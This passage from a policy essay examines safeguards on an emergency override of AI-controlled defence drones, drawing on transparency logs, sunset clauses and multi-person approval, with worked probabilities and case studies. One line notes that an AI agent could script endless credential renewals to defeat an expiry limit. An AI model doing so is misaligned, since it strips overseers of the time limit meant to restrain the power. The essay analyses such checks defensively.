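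The calculation assumes that everyone relies on the same list of witnesses. Participants on Sigsum's mailing list discussed a case in which ordinary users trust one set of witnesses and the people who search the log for wrongdoing trust another. The operator could then show each set a different log, even if every witness behaved honestly. The legislature and the military's inspectors should therefore agree on a single list.

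The witnesses must also be independent of each other and of the operator. transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world run 15 small witness devices, but that one team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network. The site asks more independent organizations to join. Fifteen custodians are harder to pressure than one, but a flaw or secret change in the type of device they all use could affect every witness.

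### The certificates that nobody noticed

The best field evidence comes from Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that Laurie and colleagues specify. When a browser connects to a website, the site proves its identity with a certificate signed by a company called a certification authority. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can vouch for any site, so one careless or hacked authority can undermine the rest. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Certificate Transparency, a response to that attack, lets website owners find false certificates for their sites, though it doesn't stop authorities from issuing them. Many browsers now require proof that an authority has submitted a certificate to at least two logs.

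In September 2025 the logs led to the discovery of a serious lapse that had gone unnoticed for more than a year. Cloudflare describes it in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The company runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up website addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker who had one of them and could intercept a user's traffic might have impersonated the service if the user's device trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Android, and Apple's and Mozilla's software did not. Fina said that it had been running internal tests and had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

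The first public warning in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after Fina issued the first certificate. Fina had revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour of issuing them, which suggests somebody there had noticed some of the mistakes. Others stayed valid for weeks, and one for more than three months. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September that three were still valid.

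Cloudflare did not notice the problem itself, although it operates some of the logs and runs a service that warns customers about certificates they did not request. That service did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare also had so many certificates of its own that staff could not keep up with the alerts, and because of the noise it had not switched them on for all its domains. After outsiders spotted the problem, Cloudflare staff misjudged two reports before acting on a third, which was posted to a public mailing list. They then declared an incident and had a list of nine certificates 15 minutes later. Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

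A log helps detect problems only if someone reads it. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes between checking that an operator runs a log correctly and checking its entries for signs of wrongdoing, and warns that people often forget some of the checks once they have done others. The certificate logs could have passed every test of their hashes during those eighteen months. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* had defined the security of such logs in terms of auditors who keep challenging the operator, and someone must also keep checking the entries.

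The discovery also involved luck. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not require proof of logging, so Fina's certificates would have worked in them even if Fina had never submitted them to a log. Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". The case shows that a public log can expose an error that the victim missed, but not how many false certificates the logs catch or deter.

Searches by strangers helped in the Cloudflare case, but strangers could not search a military override log. Named readers would have to search it instead, and they would need testing. An inspector could enter a harmless test override at a random time each month, without warning the readers, and measure how long they take to report it. A test certificate for 1.1.1.1 would have revealed the gap in Cloudflare's alerts on the first day.

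## Time limits and sunset clauses

An expiry date can end an override even if nobody is watching, whereas a log has no effect until somebody reads it. Expiry also means that people who want to keep the override must organize to renew it, instead of those who object having to organize to stop it.

### Credentials that die and laws that lapse

Suppose the drones obey an emergency order only if it comes with a credential, a short digital file that names the commander, the permitted area and an expiry time. The issuer signs the credential, so nobody can alter the time without invalidating the signature. Each drone checks the signature and compares the expiry time with its own clock. After the expiry time, 02:00 the next day, it rejects the credential, and the commander has to ask for another. The short-lived credentials of He and Yu's cloud broker work on the same principle.

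The alternative to expiry is revocation, in which a credential stays valid until the issuer cancels it. An enemy or a disloyal officer can block the cancellation by jamming the drones' radio link. Expiry needs no message, so jamming cannot prolong the override. But jamming can also block a renewal, and the drones might then stop defending the country during a long attack. The credential should therefore last at least as long as the longest radio interruption the designer expects.

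Software expiry depends on an accurate clock. Someone who sets a drone's clock back by an hour gains an extra hour of override, and many devices take the time from satellite signals that an enemy can fake. The designer can use a clock that only moves forward, or avoid the need for a clock by capping the number of missiles per credential.

Automatic renewal can also defeat a time limit. An engineer who is tired of interruptions can write a script that requests a new credential every 23 hours, and an AI agent could write the same script in seconds. The override then never ends, even though each credential expires on time. Requiring a person to sign each renewal prevents this, provided the script can't use that person's signing key.

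Some programs check a credential only when a session begins. A session the commander opens at 01:59 may then stay open for days after the credential expires at 02:00. Laws can have the same gap, as an American surveillance law did in 2026.

The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset clause in a single statute from a general sunset law, which puts many agencies or programmes through regular review. Texas, for example, has a commission that reviews its state agencies on a rotating schedule. Emergency powers normally have sunset clauses, but much of the statistical evidence comes from general sunset laws.

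### Choosing the terms

The table compares four powers that expire unless someone renews them.

| Power | First period | Who can renew it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of emergency, South Africa | 21 days | The National Assembly, for up to three months at a time | It ends |
| State of exception, El Salvador | 30 days | The legislature or the executive, by a new decree | It ends and the suspended rights return |
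| Most temporary powers in the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 | Two years | Ministers, with Parliament's approval, for up to six months | They end |
| Section 702 surveillance, United States | Until a date in the statute | Congress, by a new law | The law ends, but existing authorizations continue |

The right length for an override's first period depends on how quickly the renewing body can meet and learn what happened. Three officers can do that in a day, while a parliament may need two or three weeks. A longer first period gives whoever uses the override more time to do harm before anyone has to approve it.

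Who can renew an override matters more. If the person using an override can renew it alone, as a US president can each year under the National Emergencies Act, the expiry date is little more than a reminder to renew. Neither the drone commander nor an officer the commander appoints should be able to renew the override.

A power can also be subject to regular votes without expiring by default if a vote is missed. Every six months, British ministers had to arrange a vote in the House of Commons on whether the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act should continue. If the Commons had voted no, ministers would have had 21 days to end them. If no vote had taken place, the powers would have stayed in force until the Act's two-year limit, which was the only point at which they would end by default.

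Another choice is how large a majority each renewal needs. Section 37 of South Africa's constitution requires a majority of all members of the National Assembly for the first extension and 60% for every later one, after a public debate. Because the rule counts all members, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed thresholds that rise further. A simple majority could continue an emergency for the first two or three months, but successive two-month renewals would then need 60%, 70% and finally 80%. Nearly everyone supports strong measures in the shock after an attack, so a high threshold then would mostly cause delay. Later, as opposition grows, the rising threshold lets a minority end the measures by voting against renewal.

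If the majority needed to extend an emergency keeps rising, a fifth of the legislature could end a power that the country still needs, or demand unrelated favours for keeping it. A government can also try to avoid the higher thresholds by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day. The rule should therefore count earlier emergencies when setting the required majority, unless enough time has passed since they ended.

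The last choice is how to treat acts already under way when the power ends. The drones can reject any launch order not yet carried out, even if the commander gave it before the deadline. Surveillance can stop at once, but the law must also settle whether officials may keep searching what they have collected.

### How long a renewable power lasts

Suppose a power runs for *T* days at a time, and each renewal succeeds with probability *r*, whatever happened before. The power always lasts for the first period. It reaches the second with probability *r*, the third with probability *r*², and so on. Its expected duration is therefore

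*T*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *T*/(1 − *r*)

A 30-day power with a 95% chance of renewal at each expiry lasts 600 days on average. At 99%, the average is 3,000 days, more than eight years. A short time limit therefore gives little protection when renewal is a formality.

A hard cap ends the power after *n* periods, even if many people want to keep it. The expected duration becomes *T*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*). The table uses 30-day periods and a cap of six periods, or 180 days.

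| Chance of each renewal | Average duration, no cap | Chance of lasting over 360 days, no cap | Average duration, 180-day cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 days | 0.02% | 59 days |
| 80% | 150 days | 7% | 111 days |
| 95% | 600 days | 54% | 159 days |
| 99% | 3,000 days | 89% | 176 days |

The cap makes a very large difference where the renewing body almost never refuses, and almost none where it often refuses. But it also ends the power on day 180 of a 200-day war. In the drone case, that could leave the country undefended if two of the AI systems still don't work. A cap is safer if nobody can extend the old override but the legislature can pass a new law for a long war through the ordinary process.

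Requiring a larger majority at each renewal works like a softer cap, because the chance of renewal, *r*, falls with each vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power runs for 60 days at a time and that *r* is 95% at the first vote, 80% at the second, 60% at the third and 30% after that. The power would last about 202 days on average, compared with 1,200 days if *r* stayed at 95%.

The formula treats *r* as fixed, but *r* may depend on *T*. Halving the period to 15 days would halve the average duration only if legislators still renewed 95% of the time. If they renewed 97.5% of the time, perhaps because little changes in two weeks, the average would still be 600 days.

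Short periods help when the renewing body is honest. Suppose an emergency is equally likely to end on any day and lasts 100 days on average, and legislators renew the power only while the emergency continues. With 30-day periods, the power outlasts the emergency by about 16 days on average. With 180-day periods, it does so by about 116 days. If a legislature renews out of habit or obedience, only a cap or a higher threshold makes much difference, and even those might not be enough in a case like El Salvador's.

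### Fifty-seven extensions in El Salvador

The constitution of El Salvador (1983) allows the government or the legislature to suspend certain rights for up to 30 days during events such as war, rebellion or serious public disorder. The rights then return in full unless they issue a new decree extending the suspension "for an equal period", which they can do if the circumstances that led to it continue.

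El Salvador's legislature approved the current state of exception on 27 March 2022, after a surge in murders killed more than 80 people. According to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026), it has approved the 57th extension, which runs from 27 November to 27 December 2026. When that extension ends, the state of exception, which has a 30-day limit, will have lasted four years and nine months.

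If refusal had been an independent 5% chance at each of those votes, 57 renewals in a row would have had only about a 5% chance of happening. The actual chance of refusal was probably lower. La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) describes a legislature dominated by Nuevas Ideas, President Nayib Bukele's party. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026) reported that the 56th extension passed with 57 votes. That is 95% of the 60-seat legislature, far above the 80% required in the last stage of Ackerman's scheme. A rising majority requirement protects people only where the opposition holds enough seats to block a renewal.

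A hard cap would have required the state of exception to end, but someone independent would have had to enforce it. The constitution may already contain a cap, since "for an equal period" could mean a single extension, or 60 days in total. But the legislature has treated each extension as grounds for another.

The harm grows the longer emergency powers last. La Prensa had counted more than 93,000 arrests by September 2026. Mateos (2026) reported in *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción* that Amnesty International had counted 470 deaths in custody since 2022 and had accused the state of crimes against humanity.

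The renewals may have had public support, since murders fell steeply and Bukele won re-election in 2024 by a landslide. But the constitution's test is whether the original circumstances continue, and a popular power can still fail it. A government that says it has defeated the gangs has a weaker case for needing the emergency, though it can argue that the gangs will return if the emergency ends. A commander used to running the drones without the AI systems' agreement could make the same argument, citing each quiet week as evidence that the override was working.

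### The lapse of Section 702

In the United States, by contrast, Congress let Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expire. The act generally requires the government to obtain a court order for each person it wants to monitor, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, added in 2008, allowed agencies to target foreigners abroad without a separate order for each, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Instead, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted general procedures to a special court, which could approve them for up to a year. The government could then direct communications companies to help.

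Section 702 shows what happens when a valuable exception reaches its end date, although it was never limited to emergencies. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that agencies used it each year to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners. By the government's account, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group that campaigns for tighter rules, objects that the programme routinely sweeps in Americans' e-mails, messages and calls.

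The end date repeatedly gave critics leverage. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 law made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). This is some of the clearest evidence that critics can use sunsets to win concessions, though the number of changes doesn't show how much they protected anyone. CyberScoop also found that supporters and critics disagreed about what the surveillance figures showed, so the votes had not produced agreement on whether the reforms worked.

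In April 2026, members of both parties refused a longer renewal unless it at least required the FBI to get a warrant before accessing Americans' information. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes the overnight standoff, which ended in a ten-day extension. Congress then postponed the expiry date again, to 12 June.

A dispute over personnel helped defeat the next extension. President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since that announcement. In June an extension failed in the House of Representatives. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, reported that the vote left Section 702 set to expire for the first time. It expired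 on 12 June.

The lapse shows that the threat of expiry was real, but not that Congress had weighed the surveillance and found it unjustified. Some members might have voted for an extension under a different intelligence chief. An end date forces legislators to make a decision, but they can use that decision to settle a different dispute.

#### Why the surveillance continued

Under the 2008 law, any order, authorization or directive already issued under Section 702 would continue until its own expiry date. The special court had approved a new set of procedures on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group. The government could therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the law lapsed.

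The companies must still cooperate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court can hold a company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply, and that the protection against lawsuits continues for existing directives. Some lawmakers feared that companies would nevertheless go to court and stop providing data in the meantime. Such a challenge is unlikely to succeed because of a 2008 precedent. An earlier surveillance law with a similar clause had expired, and the court held that directives issued before the expiry remained in effect and that it could still enforce them.

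The end date in the statute was thus the last day on which the government could obtain a new authorization, and surveillance could continue after it. If authorizations last for up to *A* days, the power can remain in use for almost *A* days after its sunset. The drone override would have the same flaw if it expired after one day but let the commander authorize a month of strikes in the last minute. Its designers should make every order expire no later than the override, except for actions that nobody can physically undo.

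A more generous clause can leave a power with no clear end. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, another American surveillance power, expired in March 2020, but the government could keep using it in investigations that had begun before that date, which can last for years.

There is a reasonable case for a transition period. Losing an intelligence source overnight because of a deadlock could lead to deaths, and fear of this may push legislators into renewing a law without reading it closely. The Brennan Center used the transition clause to argue that members of Congress did not have to accept a renewal without privacy protections. A transition period therefore makes the expiry less effective, but it can help those who want to change the law. A fixed period of perhaps 30 days would give Congress some extra time without letting surveillance continue for most of another year.

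An expiry date is a much weaker limit if whoever uses a power can recreate it by decree. Once the last authorization expires, the government will generally need individual court orders again. But on 6 June two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to have the intelligence agencies identify the targets they might lose and, "if necessary", draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

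#### The fight over renewal

Congress had not renewed Section 702 by 20 November 2026, when Sledge (2026) reported on the negotiations in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to renew it before the end of the year. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought tighter rules, opposed renewing it without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to achieving them.

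Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Himes predicting "a very different 702" if Congress waits until early next year. Himes meant this as a reason to hurry, but it also supports the argument for sunsets, because the lapse has given critics a chance to rewrite a law they could otherwise change only by assembling a majority against it.

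Baratta also reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members who oppose the surveillance would then have to vote against the whole bill. Under a sunset clause, the power continues only if Congress votes to renew it, but that vote can be part of a larger bill. A designer can require a separate vote on each renewal. That rule may hold for an override below the level of statute, such as a military order, but a national legislature can usually set aside its own earlier rule by passing another law.

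### Another power without a clock

Britain's Coronavirus Act is a more reassuring example. It became law on 25 March 2020, and the Commons voted to keep its temporary powers by 330 votes to 24 that September and by 484 to 76 the following March. In October 2021 members let them continue without a recorded vote. But ministers had already ended some of the powers early, and most of the rest expired as scheduled in March 2022. The government extended only a few, including some on remote court hearings.

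This strong power ended roughly on time in a country with an active opposition, a free press and working courts. It is hard to credit the sunset clause for that, because vaccines had made the emergency less severe and ministers had less reason to keep the power. The lopsided votes suggest that the regular reviews alone would not have stopped a government that wanted to keep it.

The clause also did not cover most of England's lockdown rules, which ministers imposed under a permanent law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Individual regulations under that Act had their own end dates, but ministers could make new regulations. Even if the Coronavirus Act had ended on its first day, the main legal basis for the lockdowns would have remained in place.

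In March 2020 South Africa avoided the strict time limits in its constitution by declaring a national state of disaster under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency under section 37. A minister could extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a vote in the National Assembly, and did so until April 2022, so the 60% rule never applied to the two years of restrictions. The choice may have been legally sound, and even milder, because the measures did not require all the powers of a constitutional emergency.

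A time limit should therefore apply to an action, whichever power people use to take it. Suppose the drone override expires after a day, but a technician can put the AI systems into a maintenance mode in which the drones fire without the systems' agreement. When the override expires, the commander can ask the technician to turn on maintenance mode. Time spent under either power needs to count toward the same one-day limit.

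### What researchers have measured

In *An Iridescent Sunset*, Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt (2025) tried to measure the effects of sunset laws in American states. Legislatures there began in the 1970s to schedule agencies for abolition unless lawmakers renewed them. *New Research*, published by the Cicero Institute, where Quandt works, describes the data as covering each state from 1963 to 2022. Jones and Quandt used two methods. The first, staggered difference-in-differences, relies on states having adopted the laws in different years. It compares the change in an adopting state's economy with the change in other states' economies over the same period. The second, synthetic control, builds a weighted mix of other states that together resembled the adopting state before the law, then measures how far the two diverge afterwards.

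Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute reports that adoption was associated with a rise in real output per person of about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years. That is too much to accept at face value, because it implies about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would more than double the usual American growth rate. Quandt acknowledges that the average effect is meaningfully smaller after excluding poorly matched states, that some groups of states show small or negative effects, and that the largest estimates come from a subset of states. An energy boom, migration or some other change in those states could explain part of the result.

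The study concerns ordinary regulation, and economic output cannot show whether an emergency power ended on time or was misused. Its more useful finding for overrides is that the gains from reviewing agencies came mainly in the early rounds and tended to taper off after about five years. Quandt suggests that the first reviews removed the weakest agencies, then the survivors learned how to pass and the process became routine. By the 1990s several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with softer audits. Renewal can thus become habitual even when the stakes are low and no ruler is pressuring the legislature.

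Only four states had sunsets for rules rather than agencies, and the evidence on these is thinner. Tennessee stands out, with an estimated gain of about $3,000 per person. The Archbridge Institute summary recommends that lawmakers require a positive vote for each renewal and avoid automatic extensions. El Salvador met both conditions 57 times, so these recommendations depend on a legislature willing to refuse renewal.

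Researchers have also studied whether a sunset clause makes a strong law easier to pass. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argues that temporary laws can be valuable when a legislature faces a new danger it knows little about, because an end date lets members act now and decide again once they know more. His argument rests on theory and legislative history, and much of it applies to ordinary laws as well as security laws. But the same reasoning can persuade members to accept a power they would have refused as a permanent law. If they then renew it out of habit, the promise of an end date will have made things worse.

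In an experiment, Underhill and Ayres (2022) assigned participants to different versions of proposed laws, some with a sunset clause, and asked how much they supported them. Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They raised support for conservative laws, mainly because liberal participants became more willing to accept those laws, but conservative participants did not become more willing to accept liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect. The experiment is good evidence that an end date can soften opposition to some laws. But the participants were judging proposals in a study, and in a frightened legislature the effect could be larger, or could vanish because nearly everyone already agrees.

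Legislators may not use the extra time to learn. In *Temporary Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (2018), Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov compared the theory with practice in Israel and found that temporary laws often fell short of the ideal of a policy experiment that lawmakers evaluate before they renew it. The study does not separate emergency powers from other legislation. In one Israeli case of repeated renewal, parliament passed a one-year restriction in 2003 on granting residence to Palestinians who marry Israelis, and kept extending it until a tied vote let it lapse in July 2021. Parliament brought it back in March 2022.

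In *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2022), Sean Molloy, Maria Mousmouti and Franklin De Vrieze discussed closing this gap by linking a law's end date to a formal review of how the law has worked. They wrote the paper for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad. They drew on legal analysis and examples, including emergency laws, and did not estimate how much such a link reduces misuse.

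In the drone case, the officers who decide at 02:00 whether to renew the override should already have a list of every strike since the previous night, an independent count of missiles, and an engineer's estimate of when the AI systems will work again. If any of these is missing, the system should not issue a new credential. This gives the commander, who most wants the renewal, a reason to produce the evidence on time.

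## Requiring several people to approve

In the drone example, two of three named officers must confirm the commander's override and any renewal of it. This is threshold approval, or an *m*-of-*n* rule, with *m* = 2 and *n* = 3. The simplest version is the two-person rule, in which neither person can act without the other. An override removes agreement among the AI systems, and threshold approval restores some of it among people.

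How much it achieves depends on whether the approvers really judge separately.

### Splitting the key

The simplest way to enforce the rule is to give each officer a separate signing key. The drones then accept an emergency order only if it is signed with at least two of the three keys. In digital finance this arrangement is called a multisignature wallet, or multisig. The signatures also record who approved the order, which an inspector will want to know later. But someone usually has the power to change the list of keys or the number of signatures required, and whoever has that power can get an order accepted without the officers' approval.

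When there is only one key to protect, such as the code that unlocks a weapon, secret sharing can split it into pieces called shares. Any *m* shares together reveal the key, and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. For a 2-of-3 rule, the method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

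Suppose the secret is 5. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates three points on the line *y* = 5 + 3*x*. Officer A receives the point (1, 8), officer B (2, 11) and officer C (3, 14). Any two officers can draw the line and read off the secret at *x* = 0. Officer A alone knows only that the line passes through (1, 8), and for every possible secret there is a line that does. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number *p*, which makes every secret equally likely from A's point of view. For a higher threshold, the computer replaces the line with a random curve that takes *m* points to determine:

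*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₘ₋₁*x*ᵐ⁻¹ (mod *p*)

Here *s* is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and person *i* receives *f*(*i*). The secret is a weighted sum of the shares, with weights that depend only on who takes part. For officers A and C the weights are 3/2 and −1/2, so the secret is 3/2 × 8 − 1/2 × 14 = 5.

With secret sharing, the officers have to combine their shares on one computer before anyone can use the key, and whoever controls that computer can copy the key and act alone from then on. The computer that created the shares poses the same risk, because it also held the whole key.

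Threshold signatures avoid both problems. The officers' devices create the shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place. To approve an order, each device uses its own share to produce a partial signature, and anyone can combine enough of these into a complete one. In a common scheme called BLS, a complete signature is *sH*, where *H* is a point on a mathematical curve that the software calculates from the text of the order. Since *s* is a weighted sum of the shares, so is the signature:

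*sH* = λ_A(*s*_A*H*) + λ_C(*s*_C*H*)

The λs are the weights, and *s*_A and *s*_C are the two officers' shares. Officer A's device sends only *s*_A*H*, and nobody knows a practical way to recover *s*_A from it. The complete signature doesn't show which officers approved, so the system should also log the partial signatures.

These methods can guarantee that two shares were used, but not that two people thought about the order or that the officers saw the order they were signing.

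### How many approvals to require

Requiring more people to approve an override makes misuse harder, but it also makes it more likely that a real emergency goes unanswered. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes a similar problem in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the votes, and all three had to take part so that no two could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to throw the election out. It chose a 2-of-3 rule for the rerun, which can survive the loss of one part but would let two trustees collude.

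The trade-off is easy to calculate if approvers are independent. Suppose five people can approve the drone override. Each is corruptible with probability 0.05, meaning that an attacker could bribe, threaten or fool them, and each is reachable at 02:00 with probability 0.9. The chance that at least *m* of the five are corruptible is

P(*m*) = Σ (from *k* = *m* to 5) C(5, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from five. For a 3-of-5 rule this comes to about 0.0012. Replacing 0.05 with 0.9, and 0.95 with 0.1, gives the chance that enough approvers are reachable, which is about 0.991.

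The table also includes a 2% shared risk that one superior or one deception compromises all five approvers at once. If *c* is that risk, the total probability of misuse is *c* + (1 − *c*)P(*m*).

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance of misuse if approvers are independent | Chance of misuse with a 2% shared risk | Chance that enough approvers are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 24.2% | 99.999% |
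| 2 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 59.0% |

If approvers act independently, requiring four approvals instead of three makes misuse nearly 40 times less likely, but the override would then fail in about one emergency in twelve. Requiring five approvals from a larger group of nine keeps the chance of misuse at about 0.003%, while enough people can be reached 99.9% of the time.

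The shared risk raises misuse under the 3-of-5 rule from about 0.12% to 2.1%, some 18 times higher, and no threshold can bring it below 2%. Requiring a fourth approval lowers availability by seven percentage points and reduces misuse only from 2.1% to 2.0%. Halving the shared risk instead would reduce misuse to 1.1%. So once the threshold is about three, the approvers' independence matters more than their number. Below that, the number still matters a great deal, as the difference between requiring one approval and two shows.

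The probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of them for real officials. The argument holds as long as the shared risk is much larger than the chance of corrupting several people one by one, which is likely when they have the same boss.

Drawing approvers from institutions that do not answer to each other can reduce the shared risk. Suppose the armed forces, the legislature and a court each name three people, the override needs one approval from each institution, and each institution as a whole has an independent 2% chance of being captured. An attacker would then have about a 0.4% chance of obtaining all three approvals, a fifth of the figure for five officers under one superior, and at least one person from each institution would be reachable 99.7% of the time. But a false radar picture that all nine people believed would defeat this rule as well. Protecting against a shared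 deception requires giving the approvers separate sources of information.

Approvers can also become unreachable at the same time. If all five work in one headquarters, a single cut cable may disconnect them all, so it helps to spread them across several sites.

### Two officers and one president

American nuclear forces use the best-known two-person rule. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or at its launch controls, and each must be able to recognize a wrong or unauthorized act by the other. In the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers check that a launch order is authentic and then turn switches that are too far apart for one person to operate. For an immediate launch, two officers in a second centre must also send the command.

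As far as the public record shows, nobody has ever launched or detonated an American nuclear weapon without authorization. This is only weak evidence that the rule works, because the weapons also have coded locks, the military screens the people who handle them, and few people may ever have tried. Secrecy could also hide near misses.

The known lapses concern how people followed the rules. Two-person control doesn't help, for example, when both people are wrong about what they are handling. In August 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. For about a day and a half, nobody realized the warheads were missing. Several people had skipped checks that would have revealed the error. Because they all believed the missiles were unarmed, they didn't apply the special rules for nuclear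 weapons.

In 2013 the Air Force punished launch officers over two incidents in which one officer slept while the control centre's blast door stood open, against the rules. In 2014 it implicated about 90 launch officers at a Montana base in cheating on proficiency tests, either because they took part or because they knew and kept quiet. The two-person rule depends on each officer reporting the other, and these officers had protected one another, although cheating on a test is far less serious than conspiring to launch a missile.

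The rule also does almost nothing to restrain the person at the top, although it makes the two officers a strong check on each other. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the officers below confirm that the order is authentic without judging whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. If the drone officers are to limit the commander's override, their instructions must let them refuse because they doubt that there is an attack, and someone other than the commander must decide their promotions.

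### Second checks that were rarely independent

Far more data on two-person checks comes from hospitals than from missile silos. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, for much the same reason that an army might require two officers to launch a missile. The check is supposed to be independent, with each nurse working out the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, and the second may see what the first described even if it is wrong.

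In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and explained in detail how to do it. The nurses carried out an independent check for only 36 of the 3,563, or 1%. They did a primed check for 92.5%, which made compliance look excellent on paper, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

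The primed checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. Where policy required a double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses without a complete check, counting small departures from procedure as errors. After adjustment for differences between nurses and patients, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes on average.

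Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when they didn't have to, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps people check more carefully when they choose to, or perhaps the nurses who asked for help were more careful anyway. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

Earlier research was no more conclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organization, responded in *Published Review of Independent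 Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but defended the selective use of independent checks. That was a fair reply, because the studies had hardly tested independent checks.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized trial published in March 2026, has since done so. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in simulations with errors planted among the medicines. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%. This is good evidence that a second person can help, but the pairs caught only about a third of the errors that single checks would have missed. If two nurses each missed 33.7% of errors independently, both would miss only about 11%, and the pair would catch about 89% instead of 77.7%.

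Part of the reason may be that an error that is hard for one nurse to see is also hard for another. The trial also found social loafing, in which people make less effort because someone else is checking too. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. A second check did not significantly improve their detection rate, whereas it raised the rate for experienced nurses from 63.2% to 82.5%. Requiring an inexperienced officer's approval under the drone rule might therefore add little scrutiny.

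Two people can also miss a mistake in the step they are checking. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. Haste and staffing explain some of these failures. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles.

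A drone officer who confirms an override on the commander's word is doing a primed check. Each officer should instead look at the data and record a judgement before hearing from the commander or the other officers. Independent checks are slower, and in the trial they took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. If a missile attack doesn't leave that much time, the officers need to be watching the radar before the request arrives.

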